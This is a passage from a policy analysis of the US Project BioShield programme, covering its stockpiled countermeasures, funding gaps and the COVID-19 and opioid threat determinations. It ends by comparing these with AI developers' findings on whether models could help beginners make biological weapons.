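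### Smallpox vaccine and the mpox outbreak

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. But Kadlec writes that after the 2001 attacks, intelligence suggested that Iraq, Russia and North Korea had the virus for use as a weapon.

The United States bought enough of the traditional vaccine for 300 million people. It did not need a material threat determination to do so, because Congress had already ordered HHS in 2002 to secure enough for the whole population. BioShield's main contribution was a safer vaccine.

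For every million people who received the traditional vaccine, one or two died and 15 to 50 had life-threatening complications. At those rates, vaccinating 300 million people would kill 300 to 600 and endanger the lives of another 4,500 to 15,000. A government might accept that during a smallpox epidemic but hardly as a precaution. The danger was greater for people with eczema or weakened immune systems.

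In June 2007 HHS ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine from Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company, for $500 million, enough for 10 million people at two doses each. The vaccine had advantages that VaxGen's anthrax vaccine had lacked: HHS had been paying two companies to research a safer smallpox vaccine since 2003, scientists had already shown that this one protected animals, and Congress had by then allowed milestone payments. Bavarian Nordic completed the first delivery by July 2010.

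The vaccine, now called Jynneos, also protects against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. Thanks to preparations for smallpox, the United States already had a vaccine that FDA had approved for both diseases when mpox spread across the country in 2022. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) lists the vaccine and two smallpox antivirals among the products used to curb the outbreak.

The *New York Times* reported in August 2022 that most of the government's roughly 20 million doses of the vaccine had expired, and that only about 2,400 in the stockpile were usable when the mpox outbreak began. Officials had been waiting for a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. The FDA has since licensed that version, and ASPR plans to buy it, partly to replace the doses used against mpox.

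The evidence for the antivirals is weaker. The National Institutes of Health reported in 2024 that one of them, Tpoxx, did not make mpox lesions heal faster in two randomised trials. Tpoxx might still work against smallpox, but its approval for that disease is based on animal tests because there are no human cases to study.

### Contracts and products then and now

By early 2013 HHS had awarded 11 BioShield purchase contracts worth $2.686 billion to seven companies. The companies had supplied eight products, all against the four threats with the earliest determinations. These figures come from a brief by Kadlec that argued for renewing BioShield and was funded by the biotechnology industry's trade association. His spending breakdown came from BARDA, so it is more dependable than his conclusion that the programme had met its objectives.

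In July 2024 ASPR reported a total of 39 products and more than $12 billion over 20 years. The dollar figures are not directly comparable, because ASPR's total may include development spending as well as purchases.

The number of products had not risen by the time of ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), although the target was 43. The document's text gives 27 as the number that had reached the stockpile or were held for it by their manufacturers, but its performance table gives 34. An undated ASPR web page gives 23. Timing and the way officials count new versions of old products may explain the differences, but ASPR does not reconcile them.

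ASPR also reports that BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances by March 2026, but that total includes influenza products and diagnostic tests that BioShield did not fund. BioShield's own approval rate is a better measure. HHS chose 36 products for BioShield that FDA had not already approved, and 22 of them (61%) had won approval by July 2024. That is far above the one in six that Kadlec gives for drugs entering trials at large companies. However, the comparison overstates BioShield's success, because it usually supports products that have already survived the early stages, when many others fail.

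In April 2026, BARDA signed a contract worth up to $482 million with Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, for the antibiotic cefiderocol. BARDA placed its first order, for $36.9 million, in August, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. Doctors already use the drug against resistant urinary infections and pneumonia. Under the contract, Shionogi is to study it against plague and melioidosis and plan a manufacturing site in the United States.

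Cefiderocol also treats ordinary patients, so its manufacturer, Shionogi, does not depend entirely on the government. The drug is therefore less likely than VaxGen's vaccine to disappear if Congress cuts the budget. But BARDA placed the first order before Shionogi had completed the plague and melioidosis studies, and the order may be more useful for hospitals than for biodefence.

### Which threats have a countermeasure?

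The table covers the 18 entries on the threat list that have determinations. It relies mainly on ASPR's budget documents and the product list that ASPR (2024) published for BioShield's twentieth anniversary. Officials do not publish the stockpile's full inventory, so some entries are uncertain.

| Threat | Bought or stocked | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, including multidrug-resistant anthrax | Vaccines, antitoxins and antibiotics | Some antibiotics would fail against resistant strains |
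| Smallpox | Vaccines and antivirals | Antivirals untested in people with smallpox |
| Botulinum toxin | Antitoxin against seven types of the toxin | Does not reverse paralysis |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | Drugs for damaged bone marrow, drugs that block or remove radioactive material, and burn treatments | Drugs for radiation damage to the gut still in development |
| Ebola virus | One vaccine and two antibody treatments | Licensed only for the Zaire species |
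| Nerve agents | Antidotes | Quantities not public |
| Vesicants | Silver wound dressing | Treats only the skin |
| Pharmaceutical-based agents | Nasal spray for opioid overdose | Works only against opioids |
| Plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders and melioidosis | General antibiotics | No licensed vaccine in stock |
| SARS-related coronavirus | COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, mostly bought with emergency funds | Current stock unclear |
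| Hydrogen cyanide and cyanide salts | Unclear | BARDA still developing treatments |
| Marburg virus | No licensed product | Only experimental vaccines and treatments |

Marburg virus is the clearest failure. Homeland Security made its determination in September 2006, and 20 years later there is no licensed vaccine or treatment. BARDA is supporting two candidate vaccines, and in 2025 ASPR pledged up to 2,500 experimental doses to Ethiopia during an outbreak, according to ASPR's *Stand Ready, Move Fast, Save Lives* (2025). The determination made purchases possible, but it did not make a vaccine or treatment easier to develop or ensure that HHS would give Marburg priority.

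The licensed Ebola products are only for the Zaire species, one of several related viruses that cause the disease. In July 2026, with an outbreak already under way, ASPR said BARDA would start developing products against another species, Bundibugyo, as needed.

Determinations also probably don't account for everything in the middle column. The government was already stocking antibiotics in 2002. By June 2007 HHS had received full deliveries under four BioShield contracts, all for products that needed no further development. The Congressional Research Service could not see why HHS had bought those products through BioShield when it could have used the stockpile's normal purchasing process. Determinations probably mattered more for products such as botulinum antitoxin, which would have had few other buyers.

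### What the $66.9 billion estimate covers

PHEMCE's estimate of $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 covers much more than BioShield. BARDA's share, which includes BioShield and pandemic influenza, is $37.1 billion. The National Institutes of Health account for $17.1 billion, mostly for research, the stockpile for $8.2 billion, and the CDC and FDA for the rest.

About 65% of the total is for emerging diseases and for products that work against several threats. Pandemic influenza, which has no material threat determination, is the largest single item. PHEMCE estimated $1.40 billion for anthrax, $2.26 billion for smallpox, $2.95 billion for Ebola, Marburg and related viruses, and $357 million for botulinum toxin, which together make up about a tenth of the total. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of acting on the list of material threats alone.

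The figures for 2025 and 2026 are actual or proposed budgets, so the whole shortfall falls in 2027 to 2029. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that PHEMCE wants $53.5 billion for those three years, while flat funding would provide $20 billion. BARDA's part would rise from the $1.8 billion proposed for 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, nearly eight times as much. Even if Congress provided the money, BARDA would struggle to find enough good projects and factories to spend it on that quickly.

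By ASPR's figures, which include salaries, the President's 2027 request would provide a total of about $1.8 billion for BARDA's development work, BioShield and pandemic influenza. That is about a fifth less than the $2.2 billion Congress provided for 2026, and 13% of what PHEMCE says they need. BioShield alone would fall from $850 million to $725 million. The stockpile would stay at $1 billion, about half the estimated need.

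PHEMCE left emergency appropriations out of its estimate. Congress often provides these once an outbreak has begun, so total spending may be closer to the estimate than it appears. But emergency money arrives too late for a vaccine that takes ten years to develop.

### Did the purchases buy protection?

GAO found in 2007 that BioThrax vaccine worth more than $12 million had already expired, and that another $123 million worth would expire in 2008. HHS had told the CDC to keep the expired vaccine in case of an emergency, although FDA's rules prohibited its use. HHS had to buy 29 million doses to keep at least 10 million in stock from 2006 to 2011.

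Expiring stock is easier to manage for anthrax vaccine than for most other products because the Defense Department vaccinates large numbers of troops. GAO suggested that the department use the oldest doses while HHS replaced them with fresh ones, and the two departments later adopted a shared stockpile. Botulinum antitoxin cannot be rotated this way because nobody regularly uses large amounts of it. FDA can extend the expiry dates of some products after testing them, but eventually HHS has to buy more or accept a smaller stock.

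Critics have also complained that too much of the money went to anthrax. Anthrax products accounted for 61% of BioShield awards by June 2007, or 38% without VaxGen's cancelled contract. By the end of 2012 the share was 44%, compared with 2% for radiological and nuclear agents. Heavy spending on anthrax was defensible, since someone had already used it to kill people and Homeland Security considered it the leading bioterrorism threat. But that spending left little for most of the other agents on the list.

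Spending now appears to be more balanced. ASPR estimates that replacing products first bought through BioShield will cost $2.8 billion from 2025 to 2029. Anthrax accounts for 20% of that, smallpox for 24%, and radiological and nuclear agents for 26%. These are replacement costs and exclude ordinary antibiotics, so they are only a rough guide to the balance of the whole stockpile.

The best evidence that the products help people comes from natural disease. Doctors have used the Ebola vaccine and an Ebola treatment in African outbreaks, and have given botulinum antitoxin to people poisoned by accident. In 2025 ASPR donated nearly 240,000 doses of mpox vaccine to six African countries. Natural outbreaks have not tested whether antitoxin could reach thousands of patients at once, as might be necessary after an attack. A hospital treating one case of botulism can wait for a delivery.

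Kadlec called BioShield an "insurance policy", and it is hard to judge insurance against an event that has not happened. The lack of a large attack shows neither that the money was wasted nor that the stockpile deterred anyone. A rough comparison of spending with potential losses can at least show what a supporter has to believe. For 2026 Congress provided about $2.9 billion for BARDA's development work, BioShield and the stockpile. A 2009 White House strategy that Kadlec quotes put the possible cost of a large biological attack at more than $1 trillion.

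If the medicines would prevent a tenth of that loss, or $100 billion, a year's spending pays for itself when the chance of such an attack that year is at least 2.9%, or about one in 34. If they would prevent half, the threshold falls to about one in 170. Benefits in natural outbreaks would lower both thresholds. A material threat determination doesn't include a probability of attack, and the probabilities in the terrorism risk assessment are too uncertain to show whether the spending pays for itself.

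The share of the loss that the medicines would prevent is easier to investigate, but ASPR publishes little that measures it. ASPR reported that its inventory records were 99.98% accurate in fiscal year 2025. It also counted 29,354 people as trained, but 25,626 of those were views of online videos about its emergency medical stations, a service it closed that year. Timed drills in which cities hand out supplies from the stockpile would give a better idea of how many people could get the medicines before becoming ill.

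## Has a determination ever come after the harm had begun?

At least one determination came after the harm had begun. Homeland Security made its determination about SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, after the pandemic had reached the United States. The determination about synthetic opioids is harder to classify. It concerns their use in a chemical attack, which nobody has carried out in the country, but overdoses were already killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

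### When the coronavirus became a material threat

The government has not published the date of the coronavirus determination, but outside evidence narrows it to about six months. In April 2020, Homeland Security and HHS told a law firm that no determination existed for the virus. In May, Koblitz (2020) quoted that reply in *COVID-19*, a post on a drug-law blog, and asked why Ebola, plague and typhus counted as material threats when a disease that had shut down most of the country did not. The voucher that FDA gave Gilead, the maker of remdesivir, on 22 October implies that the Secretary had made the determination by then. Americans were already dying of COVID-19 in April, so the determination came after the harm had begun.

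In November 2020, Koblitz and Clissold looked for an announcement of a determination and found none, as they reported in *Not-So-Public Material Threat Determinations*. A Congressional Research Service report from September had not mentioned a determination either, and the two departments had not answered a question about its date. Koblitz and Clissold wondered whether anyone had formally made one.

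Later records make that doubt hard to sustain. When Moderna's vaccine Spikevax was considered for a voucher in early 2022, reviewers listed SARS-CoV-2 in FDA's *Material Threat Medical Countermeasures Priority Review Voucher Eligibility Checklist* as an agent identified under the relevant section of the BioShield law. ASPR now identifies the virus the same way on its public list. Neither document dates the determination. FDA also granted a voucher for Pfizer's Paxlovid when it approved the drug in May 2023, but it did not publish the required notice, *Issuance of Priority Review Voucher; Material Threat Medical Countermeasure Product; PAXLOVID* (2024), until a year later.

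### A prize that developers could not see

A voucher can influence a company only while the company is still deciding whether to develop a drug. Suppose a small firm has a possible COVID-19 treatment with a 20% chance of approval and, without a voucher, expects to lose $12 million on it on average. If the firm is sure that an approved drug would earn a voucher worth $100 million, the voucher adds 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million to the project's expected value, for an expected profit of $8 million. If the firm sees only a 25% chance that a determination has been or will be made in time, the voucher adds just $5 million, so the firm still expects to lose $7 million and drops the project.

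Keeping a determination secret doesn't save the government anything, because FDA must still award a voucher to any eligible company that requests one and wins approval for its product. Most companies that receive one would have developed their products anyway.

Koblitz and Clissold made this argument without the numbers. They added that FDA required companies to request the voucher when they applied for approval, which is difficult if they don't know that the agent qualifies. They overstated the difficulty a little, since a company could ask HHS about a particular agent, as their own firm had done in April. But a small company working on some other disease would have had no reason to ask, and HHS had not updated its published plan, the usual place to look, since December 2017. Even specialists could get the list wrong, as when Koblitz described pandemic influenza as a material threat, although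 ASPR's current list does not mark it as one.

Gilead's voucher for remdesivir came too late for the prospect of it to have had much to do with the drug's existence. Gilead originally developed the drug through research on hepatitis C and a common respiratory virus, according to Fierce Pharma's *Gilead won a valuable FDA voucher*. FDA first authorised its emergency use on 1 May 2020, weeks after officials had said that there was no determination.

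Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked Gilead to give up the voucher, calling it an unnecessary windfall because taxpayers had heavily subsidised the drug and Gilead was already earning large sums from it. Gilead refused, as FDAnews' *Gilead Sciences Won't Surrender Priority Review Voucher Gained From Remdesivir Approval* reported.

A voucher awarded late could still encourage other companies. One that saw Gilead rewarded might start work sooner in the next pandemic, expecting officials to make another determination before its drug was ready. That incentive ended with the voucher programme in 2023.

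Koblitz and Clissold also worried that issuing many COVID-19 vouchers would lower the price of every voucher, including those meant to encourage drugs for tropical and rare childhood diseases. FDA awarded only four to COVID-19 products.

### Why the determination took so long

Homeland Security's method is built around a modelled attack, so it does not suit a natural pandemic. The department started with the agents that ranked highest in its terrorism risk assessment, according to PHEMCE's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, an official description still on the government's website in 2020.

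Most of the process is unnecessary for a virus that is already passing from person to person. Scientists had identified SARS-CoV-2 only months earlier, so no earlier terrorism ranking included it. The virus was spreading without anyone having to acquire or produce it. Hospitals were already reporting patients, so there was little need to model a release to show that the virus could harm many people. Homeland Security has not said whether it invented an attack scenario for the virus or went without one.

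The current entry on ASPR's list also covers SARS-CoV-1, the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Because the statute does not require an attacker, Homeland Security could have made a determination about that virus, or about the whole group, well before 2020.

Koblitz suggested other reasons for the delay. Officials may have feared giving a windfall to the maker of a blockbuster drug, or thought that companies already had enough reason to work on COVID-19. They may also have remembered the public anger in March 2020, when FDA gave remdesivir incentives meant for rare diseases. A House bill from February 2020 would have made COVID-19 a "tropical disease" in law, so that its drugs could earn a different voucher without waiting for Homeland Security.

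A simpler explanation is that officials hardly needed the determination. A Federal Register (2020) notice lists it as only one of four grounds for allowing emergency use of unapproved products. On 27 March, when HHS Secretary Alex Azar (2020) opened the way for emergency use of COVID-19 drugs, he relied on a separate finding that the virus was a public health emergency with significant potential to affect national security. Congress supplied most of the money for vaccines and drugs through emergency funding. The main benefit that required a determination was a voucher, which nobody could receive until FDA fully approved a product. The delay is therefore good evidence that the tool suits natural outbreaks poorly, though only weak evidence that it slowed the response.

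An earlier determination for SARS-related coronaviruses might have done more, because it could have let HHS buy a vaccine against that group if anyone had finished one. No one knows whether such a vaccine would have worked against SARS-CoV-2. IFP's *PAHPA RFI*, a think tank's submission on the preparedness law, calls for BioShield to cover unknown diseases. The Secretary could not have named SARS-CoV-2 in 2015, which supports that proposal.

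### Two kinds of harm from the same drugs

The determination for pharmaceutical-based agents, the category that includes opioids, was probably made after PHEMCE's 2017–18 list and before 27 September 2023. The list did not include the category, and on that date HHS used BioShield money to order an opioid antidote.

HHS declared overdoses a national emergency in October 2017 and has kept renewing the declaration, so it was in effect throughout that period. According to ASPR, opioid overdoses killed more than 56,000 people in 2024, or about 150 a day.

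The determination instead concerns the danger that someone might use these drugs to poison many people at once. A mass poisoning of this kind happened in Moscow in 2002, when Russian special forces used a gas made from fentanyl derivatives to end a hostage siege in a theatre. More than 120 of the roughly 800 hostages died. More people now die of opioid overdoses in the United States on an average day, but those overdoses are spread across thousands of towns, where an ambulance crew usually has one patient to treat. In Moscow, hundreds of people needed help in the same building at the same time. A country can therefore have enough antidote for a year of ordinary overdoses and still not have enough at the site of a mass poisoning.

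The precedent also does not fit Homeland Security's method well, because the method concentrates on terrorists and the people who released the gas in Moscow worked for a government.

### What the FBI thought, and what Homeland Security quoted

In July 2018, the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate circulated a bulletin titled *Fentanyl Very Likely a Viable Option for a Chemical Weapon Attack*. The FBI judged that extremists or criminals could very likely use the drug as a chemical weapon. It called such an attack a "low probability, high impact event" because it knew of no credible reports that anyone was planning one.

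These judgments are compatible because "very likely" referred to whether an attack was feasible, while "low probability" referred to whether one would happen. A material threat determination requires something like the first judgment, but not the second.

The FBI expressed high confidence, but it based its assessment largely on reports of overdoses and drug seizures. These reports show that fentanyl is poisonous and easy to get. They provide much less evidence about whether a group could harm a crowd with it, and the FBI acknowledged that the effects would depend on many variables.

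On 22 February 2019, James McDonnell, who ran Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, sent the Secretary a memo about using the office's powers against fentanyl. Szoldra (2019) published the memo in *DHS is considering classifying fentanyl as a 'weapon of mass destruction'*. McDonnell quoted the FBI's view that a fentanyl attack was feasible but left out the low probability of one, as The Intercept later pointed out in *The U.S. Government Is Preparing for a Fentanyl WMD Attack*.

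The omission mattered because McDonnell was proposing work for his office, including new sensors and help with intercepting shipments, and the Secretary needed to know how likely an attack was before giving that work priority over other jobs. It would have mattered little if he had been arguing for a material threat determination. McDonnell wrote that the office would focus on quantities that could cause mass casualties, and that its work would "tangentially benefit" wider efforts against opioids.

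Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in chemical and biological defence, told Szoldra that the attack was a "fringe scenario" and the memo a "play for money". His doubts about the scenario deserve weight because attackers could choose from many other toxic chemicals. His claim about motive is harder to prove. The office's budget had been falling, and the office later paid a contractor $1.7 million to develop a detector for traces of fentanyl on parcels. But the detector could also help customs officers catch ordinary traffickers, which is a legitimate reason to fund it.

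Exaggerating the danger has also done harm. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) once warned first responders that brief skin contact with fentanyl could kill them. It revised the warning after toxicologists called the risk extremely low, but in surveys that The Intercept cites, about 80% of police officers still believed that touching the drug could cause an overdose. The material threat determination did not include the false warning and does not depend on it.

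### Buying Opvee

The usual antidote to an opioid overdose is naloxone, which blocks the drug's effects and restores breathing. In 2018, BARDA began paying the company Opiant to turn nalmefene, a longer-acting relative of naloxone, into a nasal spray. An injectable form of nalmefene had left the American market in 2008 because it sold poorly. Rick Bright, then BARDA's director, said in an HHS announcement that patients often need several doses of naloxone, and repeat doses might not be feasible after a large terrorist attack.

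In *BARDA Medical Countermeasures First Responder Engagement*, a presentation for emergency services, Laney and Lord (2023) put the half-life of fentanyl (the time the body takes to clear half of it) at about four hours. They put the half-lives of two antidotes, naloxone and nalmefene, at one hour and more than ten hours. On those figures, half of the fentanyl would remain four hours after treatment, but only a sixteenth of the naloxone, so a patient could stop breathing again. About three-quarters of the nalmefene would remain. The calculation is rough, because a drug's effect does not fall exactly in step with the amount left in the body.

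FDA approved the spray, Opvee, in 2023. BARDA then announced that it intended to buy Opvee. Its *Pre-Solicitation Notice* described opioids as "both a public health and chemical mass casualty threat". The contract, worth $110.7 million, went to Indivior, which had bought Opiant. pharmaphorum's *Indivior bags $111m contract from US for overdose therapy* reported that it included a stockpile of 200,000 doses. The contract also covers studies of children and shelf life, so the total is not the price of the doses alone. BARDA's first order, in August 2024, was worth $8.7 million according to Indivior, with yearly options to buy more over the next nine years.

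Kastalia Medrano wrote in *Fentanyl Doomsday Prepping*, published in the drug policy magazine Filter, that there had been no public demand for the product and that officials were blurring a real crisis with a hypothetical one. In a 2026 Filter article, Medrano argued that nalmefene has no established advantage over naloxone and can cause needlessly long withdrawal in people who depend on opioids. Laney and Lord also listed longer withdrawal as a drawback.

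The defenders have some clinical evidence. Psychiatric News' *Med Check* described a study in which nasal nalmefene was no worse than nasal naloxone overall and reversed almost twice as much of the breathing problem after five minutes. The researchers used remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, so the result supports nalmefene's speed but provides little evidence of how long it lasts, which is its main selling point. According to BARDA's *Award Notice* (2023), the contract also pays for a study comparing how well Opvee and naloxone work in ordinary use, so BARDA evidently considered the comparison unsettled.

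Opvee lasts longer than naloxone, so it probably suits an attack better than it suits the overdose crisis. Most victims of an attack would not be dependent on opioids, so the drug would not put them into withdrawal, and responders with hundreds of patients would be glad not to return to each of them with a second dose. Many overdose patients are dependent, so Opvee can cause them prolonged withdrawal, and a crew with one patient can usually give more naloxone instead.

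The way the government stores Opvee is another problem. Opioids can stop a person breathing within minutes, and Laney and Lord told emergency services that a central stockpile is not enough for fast-acting chemicals because the drugs must already be with the people who will use them. BARDA's Opvee stays with the manufacturer until officials call for it. Medrano asked at short notice how BARDA would get it to victims in minutes and received no answer. Police, ambulance crews and many drug users' families already carry naloxone, which gives it an advantage. ASPR is also paying to expand American production of naloxone and its ingredients, which may do as much for preparedness as the Opvee contract.

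### Fentanyl as a "weapon of mass destruction"

On 15 December 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction. This designation has a different legal basis and different effects from a material threat determination, though the two are easy to confuse.

In the White House order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Trump called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and cited both overdose deaths and the possibility of a large terrorist attack. Its instructions mostly concern trafficking. The Attorney General is to pursue prosecutions, State and Treasury are to go after traffickers' assets, and Homeland Security is to use intelligence about weapons to find smuggling networks. The Defense Secretary and the Attorney General are to decide whether law enforcement needs military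 resources. Only one instruction, to update the armed forces' plans for chemical incidents, is mainly about responding to an attack. The order does not mention HHS, BioShield, antidotes or material threat determinations.

The order has indirectly affected advice about antidotes. According to Filter's *DHS Releases Questionable Synthetic Opioid Guidance for First Responders* (2026), Homeland Security published new guidance on synthetic opioids for first responders in May 2026 and linked it to the order. The guidance names naloxone as the standard treatment and also endorses nalmefene.

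Supporters had campaigned for years to have fentanyl designated a weapon of mass destruction. In 2022, 18 state attorneys general, led by a Republican and a Democrat, argued that the designation would make agencies including the Defense Department work together instead of leaving fentanyl to drug enforcement. President Biden declined to designate it. According to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, the DEA opposed the idea in Trump's first term because it already had adequate tools. The DEA's current administrator endorsed the designation in the agency's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025).

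Better coordination is a reasonable aim, but a President can order agencies to cooperate without calling a drug a weapon. The label mostly strengthens criminal cases and the argument for military action, and both worry critics. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warned of militarised policing and abusive military force, and called for public health measures instead. Brookings pointed out that many dealers are also users who share drugs with friends. If they fear a weapons charge, they may not call an ambulance when a friend overdoses, even if prosecutors never bring such a charge. Possessing fentanyl would not automatically count as terrorism, and a President cannot rewrite criminal law by executive order, so courts would have to decide whether selling a drug can amount to using a weapon.

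### What the findings added once people were dying

The two determinations had almost opposite effects. The coronavirus determination led to vouchers, but most of the money for buying COVID-19 products came from other sources. The opioid determination led to a BioShield purchase of Opvee, which could not have earned a voucher because FDA had approved its active ingredient years before.

Work on these products began before the findings. Gilead had remdesivir before the pandemic, and BARDA had been funding nalmefene since 2018 with development money that does not require a determination. Without the coronavirus finding, patients would probably have received the same drugs, but Gilead would not have received a voucher. Without the opioid finding, Opvee would still have been on sale, but HHS would have needed another source of money to stockpile it.

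COVID-19 vaccines and drugs mainly addressed the pandemic already under way. An attacker would gain little by releasing a virus that is circulating everywhere, so the future threat is more likely to be a related coronavirus, against which the existing products may or may not work. Opvee, by contrast, can treat both the present harm and the future threat because they involve the same poison, though it does not treat both equally well.

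One advantage of waiting until people are ill is that doctors can test a treatment on patients. The largest of the three trials behind remdesivir's approval enrolled 1,062 people in hospital with COVID-19, and those who received the drug recovered in a median of 10 days instead of 15. No one can run a trial like that for smallpox. BARDA's study of Opvee could show whether nalmefene is better or worse than naloxone for overdose patients, but not how nalmefene would perform in a crowd of people who had never taken opioids.

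## Who makes comparable findings about AI models, and what follows from them?

Most of the findings about AI that resemble a material threat determination have come from the companies that build the models. A capability finding is a conclusion by a developer, an outside evaluator or a government that an AI model can, or may be able to, help cause a specified grave harm, even if nobody has caused that harm yet. The harm is often one that BioShield also covers, because developers worry that a beginner could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon.

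### Anthropic could not rule it out

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, calls for stronger protections when a model has certain capabilities. The threshold at issue was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a CBRN weapon.

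Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the stronger protections anyway and described the step as precautionary. Its policy arguably left it little choice, because it also required the protections for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic's evidence left it unsure. In one of its trials, volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, though a good written plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without Opus 4's extra protections.

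The first set of protections is classifiers. These are separate AI programs that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. They are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, and it accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block a legitimate question.

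The second set protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run Opus 4 without classifiers. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

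According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these measures while its best model still did not need them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI and the problem of small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Under the company's rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the release, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but would treat it as High.

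OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together push a model past it. This is a good reason not to judge each model only against the previous one. If five releases in a row each improved a novice's chances by 15%, no single release would look alarming, but together they would double the chances.

The test results were mixed. On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human expert. On questions about mistakes in published laboratory methods, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the median scientist. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that mostly depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

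OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They were less sure about beginners, who would still need practical skill and judgment, and they found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way on this evidence, and it chose the more cautious option of treating the model as High capability in biology. This activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level, including automated monitoring of conversations.

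### Putting beginners in a laboratory

Both companies relied mainly on written tests and expert opinion. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

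Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them safety training and goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, but there was no sign of the large benefit that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (27% with AI and 12% without).

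The models may still have helped a little. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 stages, the share of people who reached a stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

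Because so few people finished, the trial is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an improvement that size.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written instructions convey practical skill badly. But growing cells was fairly easy even for people without AI, although experts had expected it to be hard without a teacher.

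The AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The organisers used versions without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the safeguards worked.

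The trial therefore included the model that Anthropic had placed under stronger protections a month before the trial began. The result suggests that Opus 4 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because the company had to rule out the capability, and a trial that could miss a doubling of the odds cannot do that. The average beginner's results may also not predict those of an unusually determined one. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real plotter would have to find.

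These models are well over a year old. The participants also had trouble getting good answers out of them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from February 2026, found much larger effects on computer-based work. Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them. Together, the studies suggest that by 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacks but much less of the manual skill. Neither study shows what the models of late 2026 would add in a laboratory.

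### The companies' rules in 2026

OpenAI's framework has a second, higher level called "Critical", for a model that could open new routes to severe harm. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development.

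High ratings have become almost routine at OpenAI. A month after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In August 2026 it did the same for two updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and also treated both as High in cybersecurity. The rating still determines which safeguards apply, but it is no longer much help in identifying the most dangerous of OpenAI's leading models, which would take a finding of Critical.

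Anthropic now publishes its findings in risk reports that rate several kinds of harm. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and includes Claude's assessment of the company's reasoning. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had changed its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, especially when its old tests have become too easy, but outsiders who want to know whether the danger has grown then have to compare findings made under different rules.

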